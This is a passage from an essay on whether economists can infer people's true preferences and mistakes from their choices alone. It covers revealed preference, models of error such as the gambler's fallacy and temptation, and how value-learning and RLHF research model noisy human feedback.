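But choices can't establish menu independence. The person who prefers unavoidable death passes every consistency test and makes the same choices as someone whose preferences are menu-independent. An observer who assumes menu independence must therefore have reasons other than the person's choices.

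This should trouble anyone who defends universal rationality by describing options very finely. Writing h(x|X) instead of h(x) amounts to labelling each option with the menu it came from. If the observer puts no restrictions on how the labelled options compare, she can no longer infer from Karl's choices that he was worse off when he was poor. Most people who want to avoid calling others irrational probably want to keep that conclusion.

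Kőszegi and Rabin also want to keep menu independence, which they think is often a good enough approximation. They mainly want economists to admit that they are assuming it. Where the assumption is doubtful, they suggest asking people how happy they are. They cite Gruber and Mullainathan, who found that people who were statistically likely to smoke were happier where tobacco taxes were higher. This is some evidence about H(X), how well people do with different menus, and it doesn't require menu independence.

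Even so, the finding doesn't show that smokers make a mistake when they smoke. They may, or cheap cigarettes may make their lives worse whether they smoke or not, and smoking may be the best they can do once the cigarettes are there. To tell which is true, we would have to know how happy a smoker would have been if she had refrained when she could have smoked. Kőszegi and Rabin point out in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* that no data could show this, because she did smoke. They don't think this matters much for policy, since a government can directly compare the happiness of people facing high and low taxes. But it matters a great deal for finding preferences that people could have fulfilled by choosing differently, because we can't observe the well-being they would have had from the other choice.

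### The corrected claim

The rationality assumption therefore rules out less than niplav suggests. It rules out only preferences that a person could have fulfilled, given what they knew, but did not. An observer who makes the assumption can still find people who lack what they want because they are poor, unlucky or misinformed, or because of what others do. To find them, the observer needs some knowledge of their beliefs and has to assume that their tastes are stable and that menu independence at least roughly holds. Niplav is right that choices alone are not enough, because these assumptions go beyond what choices can show, but none of them requires people to be irrational.

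The phrase "on what they knew" distinguishes Romeo's case from Ines's. A smoker who has never heard that cigarettes are harmful is in Romeo's position, so an observer can say she is missing out on good health without accusing her of error. Ines knows what smoking does to her. If she could have refrained on her break, and would have been better off by her own preferences, she made a mistake, which the rationality assumption rules out.

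## The view that choices are enough

Some economists would say that Ines isn't making a mistake by smoking on her breaks. She chooses to smoke, so smoking is better for her in the only sense of "better" that economics needs. Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) defend this position in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, a critique of neuroeconomics, which uses brain studies to explain decisions. In the standard economics they describe, x is better than y for someone if and only if that person would choose x over y when given the opportunity. Schipper (2009) criticises them in *How Mindless is Standard Economics Really?* and quotes their conclusion that "welfare is defined to be synonymous with choice behavior".

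This definition weakens niplav's argument. The rationality assumption looked like a claim about people that might be false and that an observer couldn't check. But if "better for Ines" just means "what Ines would choose", there is nothing to check. In that case, economists haven't overlooked a hidden preference that she could have fulfilled but didn't, because their theory doesn't allow for one.

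### Reasons to stop at choices

For Gul and Pesendorfer, the job of economics is to predict how people's choices respond to changes in their incentives and opportunities. They pose a dilemma for anyone who brings in other evidence, such as a claim by Ines's sister that Ines really wants to quit smoking. If the claim is true, Ines might pay for a course or take a job in a building where smoking is banned, so we could test the claim by looking at her choices. If it makes no difference to anything Ines would choose, Gul and Pesendorfer call it vacuous.

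This is hard to fault as an argument about prediction, but less convincing as one about welfare. The satisfied and frustrated readings of Ines predict the same behaviour, yet on one she has everything she wants and on the other she has none of it. Gul and Pesendorfer would have to say that there is no real difference between the two readings. Someone who disagrees will probably reply that the difference could matter a great deal to Ines even if an economist can't use it to predict anything.

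Other economists rely on choices because they distrust the alternatives. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bernheim (2008) gives several reasons why a government might defer to people's choices without any theory of what lies behind them. Choices may be good proxies for well-being, a general policy of deference may lead to better government, or people's choices may simply deserve respect. In a later paper, *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bernheim adds that nobody else can observe how a person feels, so others can only make educated guesses about how well her life is going.

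These are reasons to let people judge their own lives, which is slightly different from inferring those judgements from their choices. The philosopher Thoma (2020) accepts the anti-paternalist ideal that welfare economics should go by people's interests as they see them, but she points out that the ideal doesn't settle which of a person's attitudes make up those interests. If Ines says she wants to quit, an anti-paternalist could respect either what she says or what she does.

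Bernheim's more radical reason is that there may be no hidden preference to find. He describes being troubled by a financial setback, pleased with his work, worried about a family conflict and irritated by a mosquito bite, all at once, with no overall feeling of how he is doing. He combines these feelings only when he has to make a choice or answer a question, and may weigh them differently each time. On this view, "true preferences" are a fiction that is sometimes useful.

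Even consistent choices don't prove that a person consulted a utility function. Suppose someone looking for a flat uses a checklist. She first rules out every flat without a balcony, unless that would leave none, then every flat far from a station, and so on. Bernheim cites a result by Mandler, Manzini and Mariotti that people who choose by checklist satisfy Samuelson's weak axiom. An economist could write down a utility function for her even though she never used one to choose.

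How often people form a preference only when they have to choose is a question for psychology, and the answer may vary between preferences. Someone deciding between two unfamiliar pension plans may well be making up her mind on the spot, but someone who has refused fish for twenty years is probably acting on a preference she already had.

### The machine in the black box

Schipper objects that economists can't even determine from choices whose welfare to care about. He imagines a black box that picks x from a menu of x and y. If welfare is defined by choice, the box is better off with x. We then learn that the box contains a machine. Schipper expects most economists to feel tricked and to withdraw the claim about its welfare, although its choices haven't changed. So they must have been relying on something other than choices.

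A clever enough menu of options might reveal whether the one choosing is a machine. In Schipper's story, Bob wants to marry Ann but first wants to make sure that she is human, and he accepts only her choices as evidence. He offers her x, which pays $100 if no odd number is the sum of two even numbers, or y, which pays nothing in that case. Unless she asks for x, she gets y. An educated person sees at once that two even numbers never add up to an odd one, and takes x. A machine that checks the odd numbers one by one for a counterexample never finishes, so it gets y. Bob can catch that machine this way, but a machine that says yes to everything would take x and pass. He can catch the second machine by swapping the payments, but a third could still pass the new test.

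For anyone who chooses from a finite set of options, an engineer could build a machine that always makes the same choices. The machine would store every possible menu together with the person's choice from it.

Schipper also proves that no general procedure can decide, for every machine, whether its choices satisfy a given set of consistency axioms. He constructs a machine that first runs some other program and answers only if that program finishes. Deciding whether the machine's choices satisfy the axioms requires knowing whether the program ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can determine this for every program. The theorem seems less damaging than the black box, because it depends on machines that may never answer. An observer who has a full set of answers from a finite list of menus can check them against the axioms.

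Gul and Pesendorfer can reply to the black box objection that they use "welfare" as a technical term, so calling x better for the machine means only that the machine would choose x, which is true and harmless. They also deny that economists ever set out to fill their models with "flesh-and-blood human beings". Economists can decide to study people before they collect any data, just as a doctor knows that a patient is human before measuring their blood pressure.

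This is a good defence of a science that predicts behaviour, but a weaker defence of one that advises governments. If welfare is only a name for what something would choose, economists need some further reason to promote Ines's welfare and ignore the machine's. Bernheim's reasons for deferring to choice don't provide one unless they include facts about people that go beyond their choices, namely that people have feelings others can't observe and lives that are theirs to run.

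### Comparing choices across frames

Gul and Pesendorfer's definition gives no clear answer when someone chooses x over y on one form and y over x on another. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) try to deal with such cases without appealing to anything behind the choices. They record what a person chooses from each menu in each frame. A frame is a feature of the presentation, such as a default, that can change what people choose without changing what is available. They call x unambiguously better than y, written x P* y, if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the frame or the other options on the menu.

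Suppose Nadia has to choose what share of her pay to put into a pension. The possible rates are 3%, 6% and 12%. Some forms list the lowest rate first and others the highest, and she makes these choices:

| Rates on the form | Lowest rate first | Highest rate first |
|---|---|---|
| 3%, 6%, 12% | 3% | 6% |
| 3%, 6% | 3% | 6% |
| 3%, 12% | 3% | 3% |
| 6%, 12% | 6% | 6% |

Nadia never takes 12% when 3% or 6% is available, so both are unambiguously better for her than 12%. She has chosen 3% over 6% and 6% over 3%, so neither is better than the other. If her employer had to pick a rate for her, these choices would be a reason to avoid 12% but wouldn't help it decide between 3% and 6%. Bernheim treats prices in the same way. If someone would accept anything from $3 to $5 for an object, depending on the frame, he concludes only that owning it is worth between $3 and $5 to them.

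The relation can have gaps, but it is never circular if the observer has data for every menu. Maurice preferred home to Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to home. Based on those three choices alone, each option is unambiguously better than the next, which forms a circle. But he must also choose something when all three are available. If he chooses home, mountaineering is no longer unambiguously better than home, because he has rejected it when both were available. Choosing Rome or mountaineering would also break the circle.

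To use the method, an observer has to decide which features belong to an option and which belong only to the frame. The same problem came up with Rosa's apples, and Bernheim and Rangel accept that describing options too finely would make choices useless as a guide. They suggest asking whether a feature would stay the same if someone else chose for the person. A red car is still red if a planner picks it for you, so colour belongs to the option. The order of the rates on Nadia's form affects her only because she fills it in herself, so it belongs to the frame. Bernheim and Rangel admit that different analysts may draw the line in different places. The method works wherever they draw it, but the verdicts may change.

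### Why the chosen option always passes

Say that an option is one of the best on a menu if nothing else on the menu is unambiguously better than it. Then anything a person actually chooses is one of the best on its menu. The proof takes two lines:

1. Suppose she chose x from a menu that also contained y, and suppose that y P* x.
2. By the definition of P*, she never chooses x when y is available, which contradicts the choice she has just made.

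The argument holds for every menu and every frame in the data, so an observer who uses P* without further assumptions will never find a mistake. Nadia's 3% on one form and her 6% on the other both count as among her best options. If her pen had slipped and ticked 12% on the form with all three rates, that would count too. The observer would also lose everything they had learned about her, because she would have chosen 12% when both other rates were available.

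Bernheim and Rangel regard the refusal to overrule choices as a strength. They show that P* ranks as many pairs of options as any criterion can without ever overruling a choice. If P* does not rank x above y, the person must have chosen y at least once when x was available, so an economist who ranked x above y would be overruling that choice.

The method at least leads to a more modest conclusion about Ines than the reading on which all her preferences are satisfied. If her breaks and her evenings are two frames for the same decision, she has chosen each of smoking and refraining when the other was available, so neither is unambiguously better for her. An observer can't say that she is wrong to smoke on her breaks, or that smoking is better for her than giving up.

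### Leaving out choices made under misunderstanding

Bernheim and Rangel say an analyst may drop some choices before comparing the rest, for example those made in situations that confuse or manipulate the chooser. To explain which choices should be dropped, Bernheim later distinguished direct judgements, about things a person cares about for their own sake, from indirect judgements, about the means of getting them. He thinks behavioural economics has given us reasons to doubt some indirect judgements but no direct ones.

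Bernheim gives the example of Norma, who has to choose between two closed boxes. The red box contains apples and the yellow one pears. She looked inside both earlier but now misremembers the yellow box as containing bananas. She prefers bananas to apples and apples to pears, so she takes the yellow box. If she looked inside again, she would take the red one. Norma doesn't care about the boxes themselves, and her judgement about fruit is fine. She is wrong only about which box will get her which fruit. Bernheim would therefore ignore her choice when the boxes are closed and use the one she makes when they are open. The red box then comes out as unambiguously better, and the observer can say that she took the wrong one.

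The two-line proof no longer applies to her choice, because it covers only choices that the analyst has kept. A model of error is an account of how and when people's choices depart from their preferences. A rule for discarding choices looks very much like such a model, since it covers at least the "when".

Bernheim would probably resist the comparison. He complains that many economists define mistakes circularly. They define a mistake as a choice that conflicts with the person's true preferences, and her true preferences as the ones shown by her choices when she isn't making a mistake. His own definition avoids this circularity because it refers only to whether she understands what each option leads to. It doesn't require a full theory of how the mind produces errors. The choices left after mistakes are excluded don't have to agree with one another either, since P* can handle conflicts. Infante,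 Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that economists who treat departures from consistency as mistakes are assuming a perfectly rational agent hidden inside each person. Bernheim may avoid this objection because he doesn't require consistency.

So he does have a model of error, though a thin one, and choices alone can't supply it. Norma's choice of the yellow box looks the same whether she has forgotten what is in it or likes pears best. If she takes the red box once the boxes are open, we can see that something has changed, but we need to know something about memory and boxes to say that her second choice is better informed.

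Some exclusions, however, keep the rationality assumption. Norma did the best she could given what she believed, as Romeo did. But a saver who knows her interest rate and badly underestimates what her savings will be worth in thirty years is more like the gambler who thought tails was due. An analyst who discards the saver's choice assumes that she reasoned badly, which is the kind of assumption niplav said we would need.

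The exclusions also help little with Ines's case, because she understands what cigarettes do. Bernheim and Rangel discuss a similar case, in which a person prefers y to x the day before but x to y at the time. Some people would trust the earlier choice because she made it away from temptation, while others would trust the later one because she can appreciate a reward properly only in the moment. Bernheim and Rangel say that patterns of choice can't settle which to trust, and they suggest keeping both choices and accepting that there is no verdict.

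Bernheim himself has since looked beyond choices for decisions that stir up guilt or pride. In *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024) describe each option by the sensations it produces, and combine people's choices with their reports of how they feel. They tried this on standard experiments about sharing money and found that methods based only on choices mismeasured welfare, even when people could choose between menus, because their preferences depended on what else they could have chosen. Kőszegi and Rabin had warned about this failure of menu independence.

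### The least mistaken ranking

Nadia's slip of the pen had such a large effect because P* doesn't depend on how often a person makes each choice. In *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, Apesteguia and Ballester (2015) use these frequencies to look for the single ranking of the options by which the person's choices are least mistaken.

For any ranking and any choice, they count how many options on the menu rank above the one the person took. They call these swaps, because each of those options would have to change places with the chosen one for the choice to be the best available. Taking the second-best dish on a menu of five costs one swap, and taking the worst costs four. They add up the swaps over all the choices, weighting each choice by how often it occurs, and pick the ranking with the lowest total. In symbols, if f(A, a) is the share of the data in which the person takes a from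 menu A, they choose the ranking P that minimizes

Σ f(A, a) × (number of options in A that P ranks above a).

They call the lowest total the swaps index and use it to measure how irrational the person is. It is zero if a single ranking explains every choice.

One of their examples is easy to follow if the choices are lunches. Teo eats at the same café on twenty days. On nine days the café has soup and salad, and he takes soup. On another nine it has salad and pie, and he takes salad. On one day it has all three, and he takes salad. On another it has soup and pie, and he takes pie. There are six ways to rank three dishes, and each column below gives the swaps for one kind of day.

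| Ranking, best first | Soup over salad (9 days) | Salad over pie (9 days) | Salad from all three (1 day) | Pie over soup (1 day) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| soup, salad, pie | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| salad, pie, soup | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| salad, soup, pie | 9 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| pie, soup, salad | 0 | 9 | 2 | 0 | 11 |
| soup, pie, salad | 0 | 9 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| pie, salad, soup | 9 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 19 |

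The first ranking requires by far the fewest swaps, 2 in 20 lunches, so the index is 0.1. By this ranking, Teo made two mistakes, choosing salad over soup once and pie over soup once.

By Bernheim and Rangel's method, pie is unambiguously better than soup, because Teo took soup on neither of the two days when both were available. But the least mistaken ranking puts soup first and pie last. Apesteguia and Ballester explain that P* compares two options using only the menus that contain both, whereas their own method uses all the data. If Teo has one fixed ranking and sometimes slips, it makes sense to give eighteen lunches more weight than two. Someone who thinks a choice deserves respect simply because Teo made it has less reason to discount it on the basis of his other lunches.

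In 1973 Afriat proposed measuring inconsistency by how much of each budget an observer would have to ignore before the contradictions disappeared. For Rosa this is 20%, because with just under 8 to spend instead of 10, she could not have afforded the bundle she turned down in either week. Another older measure, from Houtman and Maks, is the smallest number of choices that would have to be removed for the rest to fit a ranking. It gives picking the worst dish no more weight than picking the second best.

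The least mistaken ranking seems to be a counterexample to niplav's claim, since an observer can use it to find mistakes from a list of choices alone. But the observer has to assume that Teo has one fixed ranking, and that the ranking under which he errs least is the true one. The second assumption is itself a model of error. Apesteguia and Ballester show that the method recovers a person's true ranking in a wide range of models where people choose partly at random. Lu (2023) extends the result to ordinary shopping, where the number of possible bundles is infinite, but the extension requires a condition that some models of imperfect choice violate.

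If Karl prefers tea but always orders coffee, the method would miss his mistake, as the consistency tests would. Occasional slips cancel out over many choices, but a mistake that someone makes most of the time looks the same as a preference. On a working day, Ines smokes on each of her three breaks but not in the evening, which she spends with her children. If smoking on a break and smoking at home count as the same option, the ranking that implies the fewest mistakes puts smoking first and treats her evening without a cigarette as the mistake.

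## The view that a model of error must be added

Ines smokes more often than she refrains, so an observer who wants to call her smoking a mistake has to assume something about how she errs. Kőszegi and Rabin think economists should make such assumptions openly. They argue that, with modest assumptions, the same choices can show both what a person wants and where she goes wrong. Economists already assume menu independence, which choices can't establish either.

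### Reading beliefs from bets

The method works best for mistakes about facts. In *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008), Kőszegi and Rabin explain how it works for bets:

1. Assume something about preferences that hardly anyone would dispute, such as that the person prefers more money to less and doesn't care how a coin lands for its own sake.
2. Offer her bets on the coin, and work out from the ones she takes how likely she thinks each side is.
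3. Compare her beliefs with the real probabilities. If they differ, either the assumption about her preferences was wrong or she has a mistaken belief.

In their main example, (120, 90) stands for a bet that pays $120 if the next flip is heads and $90 if it is tails. A person makes these choices, with the average payout on a fair coin in brackets:

| What she has seen | Bet she takes | Bet she turns down |
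|---|---|---|
| Three heads | (85, 120) [$102.50] | (120, 90) [$105] |
| Three tails | (120, 85) [$102.50] | (90, 120) [$105] |
| No flips | (120, 90) [$105] | (85, 120) [$102.50] |
| No flips | (90, 120) [$105] | (120, 85) [$102.50] |

On a fair coin, the bet she takes after three heads is the worse one, however she feels about risk. Both bets pay $120 half the time. The other half of the time, hers pays $85 and the one she turned down pays $90. So she must think tails is more likely than heads. If she cares only about the average payout and gives tails a probability of p, her choice means that

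85(1 − p) + 120p > 120(1 − p) + 90p,

which is true only if p is above 7/13, or about 54%. After three tails she leans towards heads in the same way, and when she hasn't seen any flips she takes the better bet. This is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a side that hasn't come up lately is due.

An observer can also measure her belief exactly by drawing a number r between 0 and 1 at random and offering her two bets. The bet on tails wins $1 with probability 1 − r if tails comes up, and the bet on heads wins $1 with probability r if heads comes up. She thinks the bet on tails wins with probability p(1 − r) and the bet on heads with probability (1 − p)r. The bet on tails is better whenever r is below p, so the value of r at which she switches from tails to heads is her p.

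### Finding a preference behind a mistake

Kőszegi and Rabin then offer the same person bets that pay in fruit. After three heads, she would rather have 4 apples on heads and 4 oranges on tails than 5 oranges on heads and 5 apples on tails. After three tails, she would rather have 4 oranges on heads and 4 apples on tails than 5 apples on heads and 5 oranges on tails. If she hasn't seen any flips, she takes the bets with five pieces of fruit.

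Her bets on money have already shown which side she expects. Each time she makes the mistake, she gives up a piece of fruit to have the oranges on that side, so she must like oranges more than apples. Kőszegi and Rabin conclude that she would choose oranges if no coin were involved.

Suppose an apple is worth 1 to her and an orange 3, and that after three heads she thinks tails has a probability of 2/3. She then values the bet she takes at 4 × 1/3 + 12 × 2/3, or about 9.3, and the bet she turns down at 15 × 1/3 + 5 × 2/3, or about 8.3. But the coin is fair, so the bets are worth 8 and 10. By her own preferences she has lost 2, which is her regret in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

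Kőszegi and Rabin call her preferences "revealed by behavior, even though they are not implemented by behavior". Her choice is evidence that she wants oranges, because she made it to get them, but it was a poor way to do so.

Knowing her error also helps an observer judge which menus are good for her. Suppose she can choose between (120, 90) and (85, 120) on the coin that has just landed heads three times, or between (120, 89) and (84, 120) on a new coin. Each bet on the new coin pays a dollar less on one side, but she would choose the better bet and get $104.50 on average, compared with $102.50 on the old coin. If she could pick the coin, she might pick the old one, because it offers more money and she thinks she can predict it.

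### An error or an odd taste

An economist who doesn't want to assume errors can explain the same bets by supposing that the bettor likes betting on tails after heads and on heads after tails. No choice she makes could refute this. Kőszegi and Rabin call such preferences "wacky", but they have better reasons for rejecting them than the simplicity of explaining the bets by error.

The gambler's fallacy predicts what she will do in situations nobody has yet observed, such as at a roulette table, whereas an economist who explains her choices by odd tastes has to add a new taste after each new choice. Attributing the error to her also lets an observer learn more about what she wants. If she merely enjoys betting money on reversals, an observer can't learn from her fruit bets how she ranks apples and oranges.

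The chapter illustrates this with Giles and Fiona. Giles values a bet by averaging the square roots of its two payouts. Fiona does the same, except that after six heads she gives tails a weight of 0.55 and heads 0.45, and after six tails she reverses the weights. Fiona's preferences look partly random to an observer who has ruled out the gambler's fallacy, because she sometimes chooses less money over more. An observer who allows for the fallacy can work out her preferences as precisely as Giles's, and finds that they are the same.

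So their reason goes beyond simplicity, though a determined opponent could answer it. He could say that Fiona enjoys having whichever prize she likes better on the side that would be a reversal. Her fruit bets would then reveal the same preference for oranges, and the two theories would predict the same choices but would still differ on whether she had lost anything. To decide between them, an observer would probably have to ask Fiona why she bets as she does, or explain coin flips to her and see whether she changes her bets.

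The method has limits even when everyone agrees that there was a mistake. Someone with savings in the stock market may bet on a crash because that is when she would most need the money, even if she doesn't expect one. Mistakes about oneself are harder still. Kőszegi and Rabin describe a pregnant woman who would choose in advance to give birth without anaesthetic, and predicts that she will, but asks for it during labour. If she underestimated the pain, her later choice is the better guide to what is good for her, but if she lost her self-control, the earlier one is.

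Ines's case raises the same problem. If she bets in the morning that she won't smoke on her break, and then does, she was probably wrong about what she would do. But her lost bet doesn't show whether smoking was a mistake.

### Whether the gambler is wrong

Comparing beliefs with facts requires an observer who knows the facts. Experimenters who study the gambler's fallacy usually tell people that the coin is fair and the flips independent. But Noor and Payró (2026), in *A Subjective Theory of Belief in the Gambler's Fallacy*, point out that in most economic decisions the true odds are unknown. They cite research on loan officers, who are more likely to reject an application if they have just accepted one, even though nobody knows the true chance that the next applicant deserves a loan.

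Noor and Payró therefore define belief in mean reversion without mentioning true odds. For any run of flips, they work out what the share of heads would be if the next flip were heads and if it were tails, and take the midpoint. After three heads, the two shares are 1 and 3/4, so the midpoint is 7/8. After three tails, they are 1/4 and 0, so it is 1/8. A person believes in mean reversion if every run after which she expects heads has a lower midpoint than every run after which she expects tails. Under some technical conditions, they prove that such a person acts as if she had a particular share of heads in mind and never thought a flip more likely to move the running share away from it than towards it. For the bettor above, that share is between 1/8 and 7/8, and it need not match the coin's actual bias.

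Their definition doesn't require a streak, either. Someone who has seen four heads, a tail and another head may still expect tails, because she thinks there have been too many heads.

None of this supports the theory of odd tastes, since Noor and Payró also assume that an observer can learn a person's beliefs from her choices. They doubt only that the observer is justified in calling those beliefs wrong. The person may know something the observer doesn't, or may distrust what the experimenter told her about the coin.

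This doubt doesn't affect Kőszegi and Rabin's conclusion about oranges, which depends on what she believes and not on whether she is right. It matters more for their claim that she would have done better with five pieces of fruit, because that claim requires the coin to be fair. Even if the coin is fair, a bettor with good reason to suspect a trick would, like Romeo, have a false belief but no fault in her reasoning. To find the kind of irrationality niplav had in mind, an observer has to know why she thinks tails is due.

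### Random error

Researchers in value learning also need a model of error. The one they use most often is noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality, in which people choose better options more often but not always. If V(a) is the value of option a, the probability that a person chooses it is

P(a) = exp(β × V(a)) ÷ the sum of exp(β × V(b)) over every available option b.

The number β measures how rational the person is. As *Human irrationality* (2021) explains, a person with a β of 0 chooses at random, and one with a very large β almost always chooses the best option. If one of two options is better by 1, a person chooses it 50% of the time when β is 0, 73% when β is 1, and 95% when β is 3.

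*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) justifies the formula as a model of someone who settles for an option that is good enough. Suppose an observer knows only that a person's choices are, on average, within a certain distance of the best. Many patterns of choice meet that condition, and the formula gives the one that requires no further assumptions about how she chooses.

Under the formula, serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones, but no mistake is more likely than the right choice. If an observer counts Ines's breaks and her evening as the same choice, the formula therefore puts smoking first, as the least mistaken ranking does. Lowering β makes the observer less confident in that order but can't reverse it.

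Researchers differ on how much this matters. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that noise with a suitable β can approximate many systematic biases, and that overestimating β is especially harmful. But *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) argues that if noise can't explain people's behaviour even when their rewards are known, an observer can't infer the right rewards from that behaviour.

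Developers use the same formula when they train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and a program learns to give each answer a reward that would explain their preferences. Developers usually keep β fixed, which treats every comparison as equally reliable. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes lowering β for comparisons that a language model flags as possibly biased. When β is near 0, the formula predicts an even split whatever the rewards are, so the program learns almost nothing from that comparison.

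They tested this on questions designed to bring out biases, including the gambler's fallacy, using simulated feedback that favoured the biased answer three times out of four. The adjustment made the resulting chatbots more likely to choose unbiased answers. But the researchers knew in advance which answers were biased, and it is harder to say what the language model should look for when someone is deciding whether to smoke.

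### Tempted on the way to dinner

Other models assume that people err in a particular direction. A biased planner might, for example, consider only immediate rewards or weigh losses more heavily than gains. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models people who give in to temptation. Its planners multiply the value of anything d steps away by 1/(1 + kd), where k measures impatience. Someone who discounts the future this way may take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30.

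In their example, a woman sets out for a vegetarian cafe, passes a donut shop and eats there instead. Another branch of the donut shop was closer to where she started, so if she had simply wanted donuts, she would have gone there. As an illustration, let k be 1, donuts be worth 6 and dinner at the cafe be worth 12.

| Destination | Steps from the start | Value at the start | Value outside the farther donut shop |
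|---|---|---|---|
| Nearer donut shop | 4 | 6/5 = 1.2 | not on her way |
| Farther donut shop | 5 | 6/6 = 1 | 6 |
| Cafe, past the farther shop | 7 | 12/8 = 1.5 | 12/3 = 4 |
| Cafe, by a longer route | 8 | 12/9 ≈ 1.3 | not on her way |

At the start, the short route to the cafe looks best to the walker, but outside the donut shop she would rather have donuts. Evans and colleagues call her naive because she didn't foresee that she would change her mind. A sophisticated walker with the same preferences knows she would stop for donuts on the short route, so she compares the longer route with the nearer donut shop and takes the longer route.

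To infer a walker's preferences, a program calculates how likely she would be to take the path she took under many combinations of preferences, beliefs, impatience, foresight and random noise. The naive walker's path suggests either a lot of noise or a moderate preference for the cafe. She wouldn't have set out for the cafe if she had liked it less, and she wouldn't have stopped if she had liked it much more.

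The researchers also gave the program data on three outings by one walker, who ate donuts twice and went to the cafe once, by the longer route. The program assigned a probability of 0.59 to her preferring the cafe. A version that didn't model temptation inferred that she preferred donuts and treated her trip to the cafe as noise.

Of 50 people who saw the same outings, 54% thought she preferred the cafe, which isn't a clear majority given the 7-point margin of error. In another experiment, 120 people saw a walker who had gone to the cafe on two earlier outings, and they rated temptation as the best explanation of what she did next. People who hadn't seen any earlier outings more often suggested that she preferred one donut shop to the other or had a false belief, such as not knowing that the nearer one was open.

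These experiments are evidence that the program interprets walkers much as people do, but people may be wrong about strangers too. Evans and colleagues say that researchers need other ways to test such programs. Because its designers built in a model of temptation, a program like theirs could at least infer that Ines wants to give up smoking, even though she smokes three times out of four. Whether a program could discover such a bias without its designers building it in is a harder question.

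### The rational agent inside

Infante and colleagues call methods like Kőszegi and Rabin's "preference purification". An economist takes choices that seem inconsistent or misguided, attributes them to faulty reasoning, and works out what the person would have chosen without the fault. They object that this assumes a rational agent inside each person. The agent knows what it wants, but because of the person's psychology it gets bad information and its decisions are carried out badly. Economists who use this picture explain errors by psychology but never explain how the inner agent reasons, or why its preferences would be consistent.

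To test this idea, Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who takes either cake or fruit in a cafeteria, depending on which is more prominent on the counter. SuperReasoner has the same feelings as Joe, but also Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and all the information he could need. If Joe had a true preference obscured by his weaknesses, SuperReasoner would act on it wherever the food was. But even with all his information about health and pleasure, SuperReasoner may be unable to decide whether cake or fruit is better. He would still feel drawn to whichever was more prominent, and taking it would break no rule of reasoning. If he had to be consistent, he could pick a favourite arbitrarily, but that choice would not be evidence of what Joe wants.

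They also warn against reading false beliefs into choices that have other causes. Their example is a pair of choices known as the Allais paradox. Many people prefer $500,000 for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many also prefer a 10% chance of $2,500,000 to an 11% chance of $500,000. If u is the value of a prize and winning nothing has a value of 0, the first preference implies that 0.11 × u(500,000) is greater than 0.10 × u(2,500,000), and the second implies the opposite.

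Someone who misjudged the probabilities could make both choices. Some economists would correct for this error when a doctor has to use an unconscious patient's earlier answers to choose a treatment. But the people making these choices know the probabilities, because the experimenter has just told them. The fact that they choose as if they had false beliefs doesn't mean that they have any.

Kőszegi and Rabin's coin example seems fairly safe from these objections, because there is a fact about the odds of a fair coin. Infante and colleagues accept that a household makes a mistake if it pays more than it needs to for the same energy, since there is a fact about which tariff is cheaper. The tempted walker is a harder case, because Evans and colleagues treat her undiscounted values as her real preferences, but an observer could say that she likes donuts more when they are close.

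Infante and colleagues allow an exception close to Ines's case. They think a model that divides a person into a far-sighted part and an impulsive one is perhaps reasonable for a drug user who keeps trying and failing to quit, or a former user who avoids reminders of the drug. If Ines's sister is right about her, Ines resembles the user who keeps failing to quit, and the sophisticated walker who avoids the donut shop resembles the former user.

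Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, replies that economists can correct people's preferences without believing in an inner agent. He defends informed preferences, which a person can form with accurate information and careful judgement. These are less demanding than the preferences the economist John Harsanyi appealed to, which were those of a fully informed and perfectly rational self. An observer can check whether a preference rests on accurate information, and whether it forms a cycle with others, without saying anything about how the mind produced it. Bernheim, for example, can say that Norma took the wrong box without assuming that there is a rational Norma inside her.

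Fumagalli also cites experiments in which people who notice a cycle in their choices are willing to revise them, which suggests that consistency matters to them and not only to economists. But wanting to be consistent doesn't determine which choice to change. Infante and colleagues discuss the statistician Leonard Savage, who at first had both preferences in the Allais paradox and then, on reflection, reversed the second. They see no reason to think this was the only correct way to resolve the conflict.

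When information and consistency don't settle what a person prefers, Fumagalli accepts a range of answers. In one experiment that Infante and colleagues describe, students choosing between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who already had the mug wanted $7.12 to sell it. An observer who accepts that range can't call selling a mug for $5 a mistake. Similarly, if Joe has no informed preference between cake and fruit, taking whichever is more prominent doesn't leave an informed preference unfulfilled.

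This reply is less useful for value learning. Horter and colleagues explicitly assume that people have true preferences, which biases may obscure. Evans and colleagues give every walker a definite value for each restaurant. Their program can represent uncertainty about those values, but not the possibility that a walker, like Joe, has no settled preference.

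## The view that preferences are states of mind

Evans and colleagues assume that each walker has a preference between donuts and dinner before she sets out, and that her route is evidence of it. Most people think of preferences this way. If Ines wants to give up smoking, that is a fact about her mind, however often she smokes. Her sister can learn about it by asking Ines as well as by counting her cigarettes.

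This view contradicts the first step of niplav's argument, that an observer learns what people prefer only from their choices. It is less clear whether the view also avoids the rationality assumption.

### Total comparative evaluations

Hausman argues that economists who explain choices by preferences treat preferences as total subjective comparative evaluations. They are evaluations because they rank options and influence choices, and comparative because preferring tea always means preferring it to something else. They are subjective because they rank the options as the person understands them. They are total because they include everything that influences the choice apart from the person's beliefs and the limits on what she can do. A total ranking may still rest on a whim and change after a minute's thought.

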